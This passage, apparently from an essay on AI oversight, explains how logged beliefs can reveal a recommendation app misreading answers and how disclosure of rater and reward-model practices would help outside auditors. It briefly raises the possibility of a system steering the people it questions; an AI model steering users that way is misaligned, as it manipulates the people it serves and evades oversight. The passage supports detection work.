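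If the log includes the system's beliefs, developers can run a more specific check, because a consistent Bayesian learner's beliefs should not drift in a predictable direction. They could randomly assign similar households to be asked questions on Sundays or on busy evenings. If the app's belief that households like curry rose on average only after the busy evenings, the app would probably be misreading the answers it gets then.

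Logs and audits help outsiders only if developers share them. Casper and colleagues proposed that companies disclose how they recruit and train raters, how they select the examples that people judge, what kind of feedback they collect, how they check its quality, and the results of tests on reward models and policies. They did not test whether disclosure makes systems safer. Publishing a selection rule would let outside researchers spot an obvious flaw, such as a rule that excludes questions about rare harms. To find out whether a system steers people, researchers would also need a sample of the questions and answers, with users' private details removed.
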